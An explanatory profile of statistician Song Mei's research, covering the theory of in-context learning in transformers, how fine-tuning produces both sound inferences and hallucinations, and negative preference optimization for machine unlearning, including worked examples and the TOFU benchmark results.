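# Song Mei: the statistical theory of transformers and unlearning in language models

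## Who is Song Mei, and what has he said about AI safety?

Song Mei is an assistant professor in the departments of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on the mathematical theory of machine learning, proving theorems about simplified neural networks to explain why large ones work as well as they do. His closest link to AI safety is a 2024 paper he co-wrote on negative preference optimization (NPO), a method for making a language model forget chosen parts of its training data.

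In February 2025 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation named Song Mei a research fellow in mathematics, one of six new fellows at Berkeley (Schelenz, 2025). The fellowship pays $75,000 over two years, and panels of senior scholars choose the winners from among early-career researchers. Amazon had already given him a 2023 research award for a project titled "Mathematical Foundations and Physical Principles of Foundation Models and Generative AI" (Amazon Science, *Song Mei*).

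His earlier work, done at Stanford with the statistician Andrea Montanari, dealt with much smaller networks. A two-layer network passes its input through one layer of units, or neurons, and adds up the results. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018), Mei, Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen treated a very wide network of this kind roughly as a physicist treats a gas, following the distribution of all the neurons instead of each one separately. This distribution changes during training according to a differential equation. Mei and Montanari then studied how a network's size affects its error in *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019). In a random features model, the first layer keeps its initial random values, and training adjusts only the last layer. They derived a precise formula for the error such a model makes on new examples when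 both the data and the network are large. As the model grows, the error can fall, rise to a peak near the point where the model can just fit its training data perfectly, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists Mei among more than a hundred contributors to two language models that the company released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. The list is alphabetical and gives no roles, job titles or dates. The card describes work ranging from designing the networks and filtering their training data to testing whether an attacker could retrain the larger model for biological or cyber misuse, but it doesn't connect Mei with any particular part of that work. The list also includes a Yu Bai, the name of one of Mei's co-authors on the NPO paper, but the card gives no affiliations that would confirm that this is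 the same person.

### How a language model learns, and what it would mean to forget

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, one question in TOFU, a collection of invented author biographies that researchers use to test forgetting, asks for the full name of the geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975. The answer is Hina Ameen. Suppose the name takes three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two. The probability of the whole name is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Researchers write the probability of an answer y given a prompt x as π(y | x).

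The model computes these probabilities from its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a prediction. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. For the name above, the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.0. If the model had given the name a probability of only 0.001, the loss would be about 6.9, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero. At each step of training, which uses a method called gradient descent, a computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Over trillions of tokens, this gives the model a general command of language and also enables it to reproduce some passages of its training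 data.

A developer who later wants to remove Hina Ameen's name from a model cannot delete it like a row in a database, because training has mixed its traces into weights that serve many other purposes. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove such material after training. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which Mei co-wrote, defines the problem by dividing the training data in two. The forget set contains the examples that the model should lose, and the retain set contains everything else. The reference model is the model before unlearning, trained on both sets. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves like it. In one version of the TOFU test, for example, the forget set covers 20 of the 200 invented authors, and the retrained model has seen only the other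 180.

By this standard, a well-unlearned model should answer as if it had never come across the Karachi author, which most likely means giving a fluent, plausible and wrong name rather than no answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model unlearned with a version of their method calls the author Adeel Ahmed Riaz. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has, in a sense, forgotten what it should, but it has also become useless. Researchers therefore score both how well the model has forgotten (forget quality) and how well it still performs on everything else (model utility). In 2024 Zhang and colleagues noted that the field had not settled on the right way to measure either one.

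Retraining from scratch would meet the standard by definition, but the obstacle is the amount of computing it takes. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and a developer who answered deletion requests by retraining a model of that size would need a similar amount each time. Most unlearning methods for language models instead train the finished model a little further. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training procedure to raise the loss on the forget set. NPO modifies gradient ascent so that it pushes less hard on an answer once the model has become unlikely to give it.

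### His public record on safety

Mei's descriptions of his own research keep to the theory of learning. In September 2024 he gave a talk at Harvard called "Revisiting neural network approximation theory in the age of generative AI". In the abstract, available on the Harvard Statistics Department's *Colloquium Series* (2024) page, he disagrees with textbooks that treat a neural network mainly as a way to approximate a function, meaning a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. He proposed that networks often approximate algorithms, and that this better explains the abilities of language models and image generators. In an earlier lecture abstract, *On the mean field theory and the tangent kernel theory*, he asks why networks with far more weights than they seem to need can still be trained, and why they do well on data they have not seen. He ends by promising to present open problems in the analysis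 of deep networks. Neither abstract mentions safety, risk or regulation, nor does the title of his Amazon project. This is weak evidence about his opinions, since a statistician invited to a department colloquium would normally talk about statistics.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mei's name does not appear in a copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) made the same day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, which contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The copy does name several people who are listed with him as gpt-oss contributors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of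 safety, Saachi Jain.

His absence from the list does not show that he disagreed with the letter. It was for employees of frontier AI companies, so a professor without such a job at the time would have had no reason to sign it. Some signatories also withheld their names, and the list kept growing. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), about 190 more than in the copy.

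The NPO paper comes closer to discussing AI safety. In its introduction, Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for making a language model forget. A model may repeat personal details that it memorized in training, such as social security numbers, or reproduce copyrighted books, such as the Harry Potter novels. Language models that assist biologists, they write, "could inadvertently aid in the development of biological weapons" by helping someone get past obstacles in the work. They also cite European and Californian privacy law, which they describe as requiring companies to delete information from training data when users ask.

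The authors give these as reasons for studying the problem and attribute most of them to earlier work. In the sentence on weapons, they cite two other publications and claim that something could happen, without estimating how likely it is, ranking the danger against the other two motives, or recommending any policy. They tested their method on an artificial classification task and on TOFU's invented biographies, neither of which involves pathogens or weapons. They mention WMDP, an existing benchmark of hazardous knowledge, in their survey of related work but don't use it. Their evidence is therefore about forgetting in general.

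A reader also can't tell how far the introduction reflects Mei's own views. The paper has four authors: Ruiqi Zhang and Licong Lin, both at Berkeley, who contributed equally as first authors; Yu Bai, who was at Salesforce; and Mei, who is listed last. The author list doesn't show who drafted the passage on biological weapons. By putting his name to the paper, Mei accepted the passage as a reasonable account of why the research was worth doing, but he could have done so whether he thought the danger was grave or remote.

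Mei and his co-authors call NPO "alignment-inspired", which can also mislead on this point, because in AI safety "alignment" often refers to the broad aim of making AI systems act as people intend. Here it refers to the source of the mathematics. Developers commonly "align" a language model by training it on pairs of answers to favor the one people preferred, and NPO adapts a formula from that procedure, keeping only the rejected answer. Someone interested only in privacy could have adapted the same formula.

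The acknowledgements credit the compute cluster of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The center offers researchers free use of 256 Nvidia A100 chips for work on the safety of machine learning, because it believes many people outside industry cannot otherwise afford such research. It publishes lists of favored topics and considers others if applicants can justify their effect on safety. The credit therefore suggests that the center regarded the project as safety research and that somebody on the team was willing to present it that way. The acknowledgements do not identify who applied or describe the application. The team may have applied mainly because it needed computing time, as the same paragraph also thanks a colleague for sharing his chips.

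Mei's own funding, which the acknowledgements list separately, came from the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, Amazon and Google. Access to a computing cluster doesn't show what he thinks about AI risk, just as the Navy funding doesn't show what he thinks about naval strategy. The authors add that the views in the paper are their own and not necessarily those of the sponsors. It would be odd, then, to attribute the center's opinions to Mei.

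Lin, a doctoral student in the group who works with Mei and the Berkeley statistician Peter Bartlett, lists building "mathematically motivated algorithms for AI alignment" among his aims. He also lists work on transformers, the neural network design behind current language models, and on how they learn from examples in a prompt. Alignment probably comes up in his conversations with Mei, but Lin is describing his own research, and this is not a statement by Mei.

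## What does his theory say about how transformers learn and associate facts?

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Given a few English words with their French translations, for example, it will usually translate the next word too. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Transformers as Statisticians* that a transformer's fixed weights can encode a learning procedure, which the network then runs on the examples in the prompt. Mei is the last of the five authors, but they state that he, Yu Bai and Fan Chen contributed equally to the technical work and its direction, so this paper is better evidence of his own thinking than the NPO paper.

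Mei and his coauthors study prompts made of numbers because these let them compare a transformer with the best known statistical methods. Each prompt contains N examples, pairs of an input x and an answer y, followed by one more x whose answer is missing. The rule connecting x to y changes from prompt to prompt, so the network can't memorize it and has to infer it from the examples.

### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

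Suppose the prompt gives the (x, y) examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks for y when x = 3. A statistician might assume that y = w·x and look for the weight w that fits best, using half the mean squared error as the loss. Gradient descent can start at w = 0, where the predictions are too low by 2 and 4. The slope of the loss is the average of error times input, or (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 2 = −5. A step size of 0.2 therefore moves w up by 0.2 × 5, to 1. The slope at w = 1 is −2.5, so the next step takes w to 1.5. Further steps take w to 1.75 and 1.875, and it approaches 2. The prediction for x = 3 goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6.

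An attention layer can do this arithmetic. The transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the prompt. Here the list holds the example's x and y, the current w in some scratch space, and a flag that separates the examples from the question. Each attention head compares two positions to get a score, then adds information from one position to the other in proportion to that score. In the construction by Bai and colleagues, the score is the error w·x − y, and the information is minus the step size times x. Scores in this construction can't be negative, so it uses one head for predictions that are too high and another, with both signs reversed, for those that are too low. At w = 0 only the "too low" head is active. It gives the two examples scores of 2 and 4, multiplies these by the step size times x, which is 0.2 and 0.4, and averages the results, 0.4 and 1.6, to get 1. The layer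 adds this to the w in the scratch space, which completes the first step of gradient descent. Each further layer takes another step, and a final layer multiplies w by 3.

Their main theorem extends this to many inputs and other losses. The loss must be convex (bowl-shaped), with a derivative that a sum of simple piecewise linear functions can approximate to within some error ε. Its curvature must be at most 2/η, where η is the step size (in the example, the curvature is 2.5 and the limit is 10), and the best weights must lie within a known bound. Under these conditions, a transformer with L + 1 attention layers reproduces the prediction from L steps of gradient descent with an error of at most ε·L·η·B², where B bounds the size of the inputs. The error grows only in proportion to the number of steps because gradient descent on a convex loss does not amplify earlier mistakes. They also study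 transformers that fit a small two-layer neural network to the prompt, the kind of network Mei's earlier theory covered. That loss is not convex, and the error can grow exponentially.

Taking enough steps gives least squares, the standard way to fit a line. Ridge regression adds a penalty of (λ/2)·w², which pulls the weights toward zero and so makes the fit less sensitive to noise. With λ = 0.5, the best weight in the example falls from 2 to 5/3, and the prediction for x = 3 falls from 6 to 5. The transformer needs a third head in each layer to apply the penalty. The number of layers depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the penalized loss, and grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Bai and colleagues call this mild, but the network can still be deep. If κ is 10 and the permitted error is one two-thousandth of the largest prediction the bounds allow,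 their formula gives 140 layers.

Lasso uses a penalty of λ·|w| instead, which sets unhelpful weights to exactly zero and works well when only a few of many inputs matter. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives a weight of 1.8 and a prediction of 5.4. After each gradient step, the part of the layer that handles each position separately moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. The general guarantee is weaker than for ridge regression, because the number of layers grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is now the permitted gap from the lowest possible loss.

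### Choosing among algorithms

A statistician also has to choose a method that suits the data. Bai and colleagues prove that a single transformer can make this choice without a hint in the prompt, and they construct two ways to do it.

One is validation, in which the transformer divides the examples into a training part and a validation part, runs several algorithms side by side on the first, and measures their errors on the second. Three more layers then blend the algorithms whose errors are close to the lowest. The authors apply this to prompts whose answers contain different amounts of random noise. The right ridge penalty is d·σ²/N, where d is the number of inputs, σ the noise level, and N the number of examples. With 20 inputs and 20 examples, it is 0.01 for σ = 0.1 and 0.25 for σ = 0.5, so no single penalty suits both. For K possible noise levels, they prove that a transformer can come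 within roughly (log K / N)^(1/3) of the lowest average error that any method could achieve. The theorem assumes that the inputs and true weights are normally distributed and that N and d are large.

A transformer can also test the data before fitting anything. A single layer with six heads can check whether all the answers in a prompt are 0 or 1. If so, the transformer runs logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If the answers vary continuously, it runs least squares.

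Bai and colleagues then trained 12-layer transformers on random problems with 20 inputs. On four of five basic tasks, the trained networks matched the best standard algorithm. On the fifth, where only three inputs mattered, the network beat least squares but matched Lasso only for some penalties. A network trained on a mixture of noise levels came close to the best ridge regression at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, and one trained on both regression and classification nearly matched the best method for each. Networks trained on a single task did worse on the other. They found the same pattern with GPT-2's design, which is closer to current language models than the one in their proofs.

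These tests compare predictions, so they show that the networks adapt to the data but not how they do it. Twelve layers would often be too few to run the ridge construction accurately, which suggests that the trained networks use some other method. The paper lists the internal workings of such networks as a subject for future research.

### Do language models really work this way?

It is easy to confuse three claims here: that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, and that large language models use them.

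Bai and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, and later work has added to the list of algorithms. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) concerns a version of gradient descent for yes-or-no outcomes. Its literature review also describes a 2025 proof that transformers can estimate the probabilities in a network of linked variables from examples in the prompt. However, the proofs by Bai and colleagues replace softmax, the function that standard transformers use to turn scores into attention weights, with a simpler function. They cite experiments in which the replacement worked as well as softmax on many language tasks.

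Their theorem on training guarantees that if a network's weights have the lowest possible loss on n training prompts, the network will also do well on new prompts of the same kind, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem does not show that gradient descent will find those weights, and it might not, because a transformer's loss is not convex. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) takes up this question for a simplified linear transformer. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the result, the best possible weights carry out one step of gradient descent, adjusted for how the inputs vary. This makes the account more plausible, since the best weights run a recognizable algorithm, but it does not show that training reaches them. The experiments by Bai and colleagues are more direct evidence that ordinary training can produce networks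 with the predicted abilities.

The claim about language models is the weakest. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that researchers in this field train their networks only on example prompts, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text. They also found that earlier constructions similar to the one above require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, while the matrices in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, are much less sparse. Their strongest argument is that gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but rearranging the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answers. Language models could still use some related procedure that depends on order, and Shen and colleagues conclude only that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

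Researchers who look inside language models have mostly found other mechanisms. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing these heads made in-context learning significantly worse. Other heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of a task such as "give the antonym". *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared both kinds of head in twelve models in 2025 and found that function-vector heads mattered more, especially in larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) traces the steps in a model trained on text and finds a memory lookup but no step resembling a gradient update.

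A language model might both look up labels and fit lines to numbers, since these are different tasks. For the language tasks researchers have examined, though, the evidence now favors lookup and task representations over gradient descent. *Transformers as Statisticians* is best read as a theory of what the transformer architecture can do.

### When a model connects facts it learned in training

Mei's later work on association concerns facts a model has stored in its weights. If a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) on the sentence "Alice lives in Paris", the model may then say that Alice speaks French, although this was not in any training text. This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, a term Berglund and colleagues introduced in 2023. In their experiment, as *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts, a model learned from descriptions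 that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When asked to play Pangolin, the model answered in German.

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were true. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces both hallucinations and sound inferences. On their account, a model learns to associate concepts that occur together, whether or not they are causally linked. If they are, such as where someone lives and what language they speak, the model makes a sound inference. Otherwise, it hallucinates. The eight authors, all at Berkeley, include Mei, again listed last, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI. Some of the funding came through Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the authors wrote in a checklist for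 the NeurIPS conference that the work "does not have a direct societal impact".

Huang and colleagues tested five open models with seven to nine billion weights each. They invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20, each with its own pair of facts, such as being born in Brazil and programming in Assembly. The models saw both facts for four people in each group and only the first fact for the other 16. The researchers then checked how highly each model ranked the missing second fact among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. One set of fact pairs matched real cities with their languages. The other four sets were arbitrary, including cities paired with the wrong languages. The table gives the average ranks over three runs.

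| Model | City and its language | City and wrong language | Birth country and programming language | Profession and disliked color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

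A model that had learned only that the answer should be a color, and picked one of the five colors at random, would average 2. Seventeen of the 20 results for arbitrary pairs are better than that, some by a wide margin, so the models often learned the arbitrary connections from four examples. A few results are barely better than guessing, and Qwen did worse than guessing on two sets. The authors acknowledge that the near-perfect results for real languages come partly from what the models had already learned about Paris and French.

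They also tried six learning rates for each model and set of pairs and reported the one that gave the strongest association. The table therefore shows results under favorable settings, and a developer using ordinary settings might see a weaker association. In another test, the researchers took 500 real people and paired their birthplaces at random with sports. All five models again did better than guessing on average, although Llama's results varied greatly between runs.

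"Hallucination" is a slightly odd word for these errors. In the training data, every person born in Brazil whose programming language is listed uses Assembly. Someone who knew nothing about countries or programming might also conclude that people born in Brazil program in Assembly. Four examples in a small dataset give the model no reason to treat this pattern as a coincidence.

### Why arbitrary associations come so easily

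To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues built a much simpler version of the task. Each training sequence has a person, a relation such as "lives in" or "speaks", and an answer. There are 80 people in 20 groups of four, and the training data include both facts for only one person in each group. A transformer with a single attention head learned to supply the missing facts for the other three.

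The result depended on keeping two of the attention head's matrices separate. The value matrix picks out information from a position, and the output matrix turns this information into a contribution to the prediction. Only their product affects what the head computes, so theorists often replace them with one combined matrix. Huang and colleagues prove that both versions can represent the same functions. In their experiment, both fit the training data perfectly, but the combined version failed completely on the missing facts.

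The difference comes from which solution gradient descent tends toward when many fit the data. With one combined matrix, it tends toward a solution with a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two separate matrices, it tends toward one with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction. Keeping the nuclear norm small favors a matrix whose rows and columns repeat the same pattern.

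A two-by-two table, simpler than the one in the paper, shows why this matters. Its columns are two people who live in Paris, and its rows are "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Training requires a 1 in three of the cells and leaves the second person's language blank. Filling the blank with 0 gives a Frobenius norm of about 1.73, against 2 for filling it with 1, so the combined matrix leaves it at 0. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 with a 0 and exactly 2 with a 1, so two separate matrices fill in the 1, predicting that the second person speaks French. They would also fill in a 1 if the second row were "programs in Java", because the arithmetic is the same.

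The main theorem quantifies this using the margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds a wrong answer's. For the missing facts, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has a margin of at least √(m₁/m₂), or 1 if that is smaller, where m₁ is the number of people in each group with both facts in training and m₂ is the number with only one. With four and 16 people, as in the tests on language models, the bound is 0.5. The margin is positive even if m₁ is 1, which would explain why so few examples are enough. For the combined matrix, the margin between the correct answer and the other possible second facts is zero.

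The proof covers one layer of simplified attention, and for the separate matrices it fixes in advance how much attention the head pays to each token. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent heads toward a point satisfying certain necessary conditions for the smallest nuclear norm, and conjecture that it reaches the minimum itself. The weights of their trained network do look like the predicted solution. Real language models also keep the two matrices separate, but they have dozens of layers and other components that could store facts. Huang and colleagues leave the extension to more layers for future work. They show that the mechanism can produce this behavior and that language models behave similarly, but they do not trace the behavior in those models to the mechanism.

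Other research suggests that fine-tuning causes hallucinations in more than one way. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) examines errors about facts that a model had already learned. After a model was trained to place an invented city called Bergadena in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but it made no such mistakes when a meaningless code replaced the invented name. The paper's proposed explanation is interference between overlapping representations of meaning. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, finds that errors spread between tasks mainly when the texts share words, and that similarity of meaning matters less. Both results are compatible with the association mechanism but make it unlikely to be the whole explanation.

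Association is also much more limited than general reasoning about new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled their training data, but none in a test of advanced reasoning. Huang and colleagues gave their models a much easier task, in which they only had to extend a pattern they had already seen in four other people.

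## How does negative preference optimization make a model forget?

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimizing log π(y | x). For Hina Ameen's name, this quantity starts at about −1.0 and reaches −13.8 when the probability has fallen to one in a million. It has no lower bound, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so training has no natural stopping point.

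Gradient ascent's steps also don't shrink as the model forgets. In a simple classifier, the push on an answer's score is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives that answer. Gradient ascent drives π toward 0, so the push approaches full strength and stays there even after the model has stopped giving the answer. In ordinary training, the push fades as the model learns because π approaches 1. The model uses the same weights for many other tasks, so continuing to push on them damages its other abilities.

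Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent on TOFU, forget quality improved briefly and then fell, and model utility soon dropped to zero. Asked who the first US president was, the model repeated "narr narr narr". Adding a retain loss (the ordinary training loss on the retain set) helped only partly. The model named George Washington and then drifted into "narrated by narrative narrator". On the smallest TOFU task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step, but the researchers found no pattern in when the peak came, which makes it hard to know when to stop training.

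### Deriving the NPO loss

NPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Let r be an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO minimizes

−(1/β) · log σ(β · log r(preferred) − β · log r(rejected)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting that controls how quickly the loss levels off. This raises r for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A forget set has only answers to avoid, so Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred term. They also double the loss, which leaves

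(2/β) · log(1 + r^β).

This loss approaches zero as r does, and it cannot go below zero. The formula therefore contradicts *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), which describes the loss as growing without bound, as the gradient ascent loss does.

The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r = 1 and W = 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Suppose the probability of Hina Ameen's name then falls from 0.36 to 0.0036, so r = 0.01. With β = 1, W is now about 0.02 and unlearning on this example has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, W is still about 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

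Researchers still often set β to about 0.1, as *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) does. W can become small even at this value because r is computed over the whole answer. If an answer has 20 tokens and each becomes ten times less likely, r is 10^(−20) and W is about 0.02. For a five-token answer, the same drop per token leaves W at 0.48.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) examined how each method's gradients affect the forget set and the rest of the model's knowledge. NPO caused weaker forgetting than gradient ascent but did less harm to other knowledge, and a smaller β made it less effective at limiting that harm.

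The loss doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. *Unlearners Can Lie* points out that a model can lower r by making unrelated tokens more likely, which may produce nonsense. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) probed two small Llama models during NPO training and found signs that negative examples alone steered them toward stable alternatives.

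### How far the weights drift

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves a model more slowly than gradient ascent in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. They assume there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so changing the prediction for one hardly affects the others. After t steps of size η, gradient ascent has moved the parameters a distance proportional to η·t. Under NPO the distance grows only like log(1 + c·η·t/n), where n is the number of forget examples and c is a constant. If all the other quantities were 1, gradient ascent would move the parameters 1,000 units in 1,000 steps. NPO would move them about 6.9 units in the same number of steps, and only 13.8 in a million. NPO slows down because W shrinks exponentially with the distance already covered, so each further unit takes several times as many steps as the one before.

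This limits the damage, because in logistic regression a small change in the parameters can change any prediction only slightly. But the theorem measures distance from the starting point, not from the retrained model, so the parameters could still move slowly in the wrong direction. The drift also never stops. Given enough time, NPO pushes the probability of a forgotten label toward zero, whereas a retrained model would usually give it an intermediate value. A probability near zero would show that the model no longer gives that answer, but its weights could still hold traces of the knowledge. The orthogonality assumption also fits language poorly, since most sentences share words and grammar.

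The researchers also tested gradient ascent and NPO on an artificial classification task, using a random features model like those in Mei's earlier work. Both methods came very close to the retrained model's predictions on the forget set within 1,200 steps. Gradient ascent then moved steadily away from the retrained model on the retain set, even with a retain loss. NPO with a retain loss moved away slowly and then leveled off.

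### The TOFU experiments

TOFU consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, all generated with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They averaged their results over five runs.

They measured forget quality as in *TOFU* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. Each question has a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same format, such as "romance" for an author of historical fiction. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase, with an adjustment for length. A low ratio suggests that the model knows the answer.

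A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models across the forget set. It computes D, the largest difference between the two models in the share of questions whose truth ratio falls below a given value. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

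On the 1% task, some older methods passed and three versions of NPO scored close to 1. On the 5% task, only NPO methods passed. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass while keeping most of the model's utility. These comparisons use each method's results from the epoch (pass through the forget set) where its forget quality peaked. A developer without a retrained model could not identify that epoch, but this matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality plateaued.

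The retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as the researchers increased the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, then fell at 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. One invented author's parents were an occupational therapist and a meteorologist, but when asked about them, the unlearned model fluently described a blacksmith and a midwife.

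NPO with a retain loss was also the only method to pass when the forget set grew to 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50%, its forget quality was only about 0.001. Raising the weight of the retain loss to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55, and a weight of 12 did the same at 90%. However, only the 20 authors in the standard 10% task had suitable paraphrases and wrong answers for the test, so forget quality was measured on those 20 even when the task was to forget 100.

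### What a high p-value means

Forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude", according to *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026). A p-value above 0.05 means that the test failed to find a difference, which could be because there is none or because there were too few questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation p ≈ 2·exp(−n·D²), where n is the number of forget questions and D is the size of the mismatch. A mismatch of D = 0.2 therefore passes with the 40 questions of the 1% task (p ≈ 0.40) but fails with the 200 questions of the 5% task (p ≈ 0.0007).

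Very different models can also produce similar truth ratios. The TOFU paper compared two language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi, after training both on the same authors, and got a p-value of 0.90. *Nullify* (2026) reports 0.96 on the 5% task for a method that makes the model decline to answer the forget questions, whereas a retrained model would typically make something up. *CLEAR* (2024), which extends TOFU to images, found that the p-value sometimes failed to reflect real differences, and switched to a direct measure of distance.

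Gradient ascent's p-values of around one in a billion on the 5% task are strong evidence that it failed to imitate retraining, but NPO's passing scores are much weaker evidence that NPO succeeded.

### Reference model bias and SimNPO

Mei helped write one of the main criticisms of NPO, along with Zhang and Lin from the NPO paper. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, argues that comparing each answer with the reference model misdirects the unlearning effort.

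Suppose two answers now both have a probability of 0.001, but the reference model gave one a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.001. With β = 1, NPO has nearly stopped pushing down the answer that used to be more likely (W ≈ 0.02), but it pushes at full strength on the one that was already unlikely (W = 1). Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias. They add that W is close to 1 for almost every answer during the first epoch, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent and the model loses utility early.

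Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model. Let p be the answer's average probability per token, π(y | x)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. With its optional margin set to zero, the SimNPO loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + p^β),

and the weight on the gradient becomes 2p^β / (1 + p^β), divided by |y|. For Hina Ameen's three-token name, p starts at about 0.71. With β = 2.5, the weight before dividing by length is 0.60, and it falls to 0.006 when p reaches 0.1. It now depends on how likely the answer is, regardless of how likely it used to be.

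On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and 0.58 for utility, against 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. The gap in forget quality is smaller than it looks, because with 200 questions those p-values correspond to values of D of roughly 0.045 and 0.065, a difference of about four questions. On the 10% task, forget quality was 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.29 for NPO. SimNPO kept the original model's utility of 0.62, while NPO's utility fell to 0.55.

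A more telling experiment split the 5% forget set in two and trained the initial model on only one half. After unlearning both halves, NPO scored 0.00 on the half the model had memorized and 0.47 on the other, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on each. This shows the predicted bias clearly, though it is an extreme case because the model had never seen half of the forget set.

Both methods harmed the model's memory of the authors it was meant to keep. On the 5% task, the overlap between its answers about them and the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.47 with NPO and 0.54 with SimNPO. Some of this may be harmless rewording. The drop hardly shows in model utility because that measure combines nine scores, giving most weight to the lowest, and several of the others rose. NPO also made the model produce odd text, such as the German words "Hinweis" and "Unterscheidung" in the middle of English answers.

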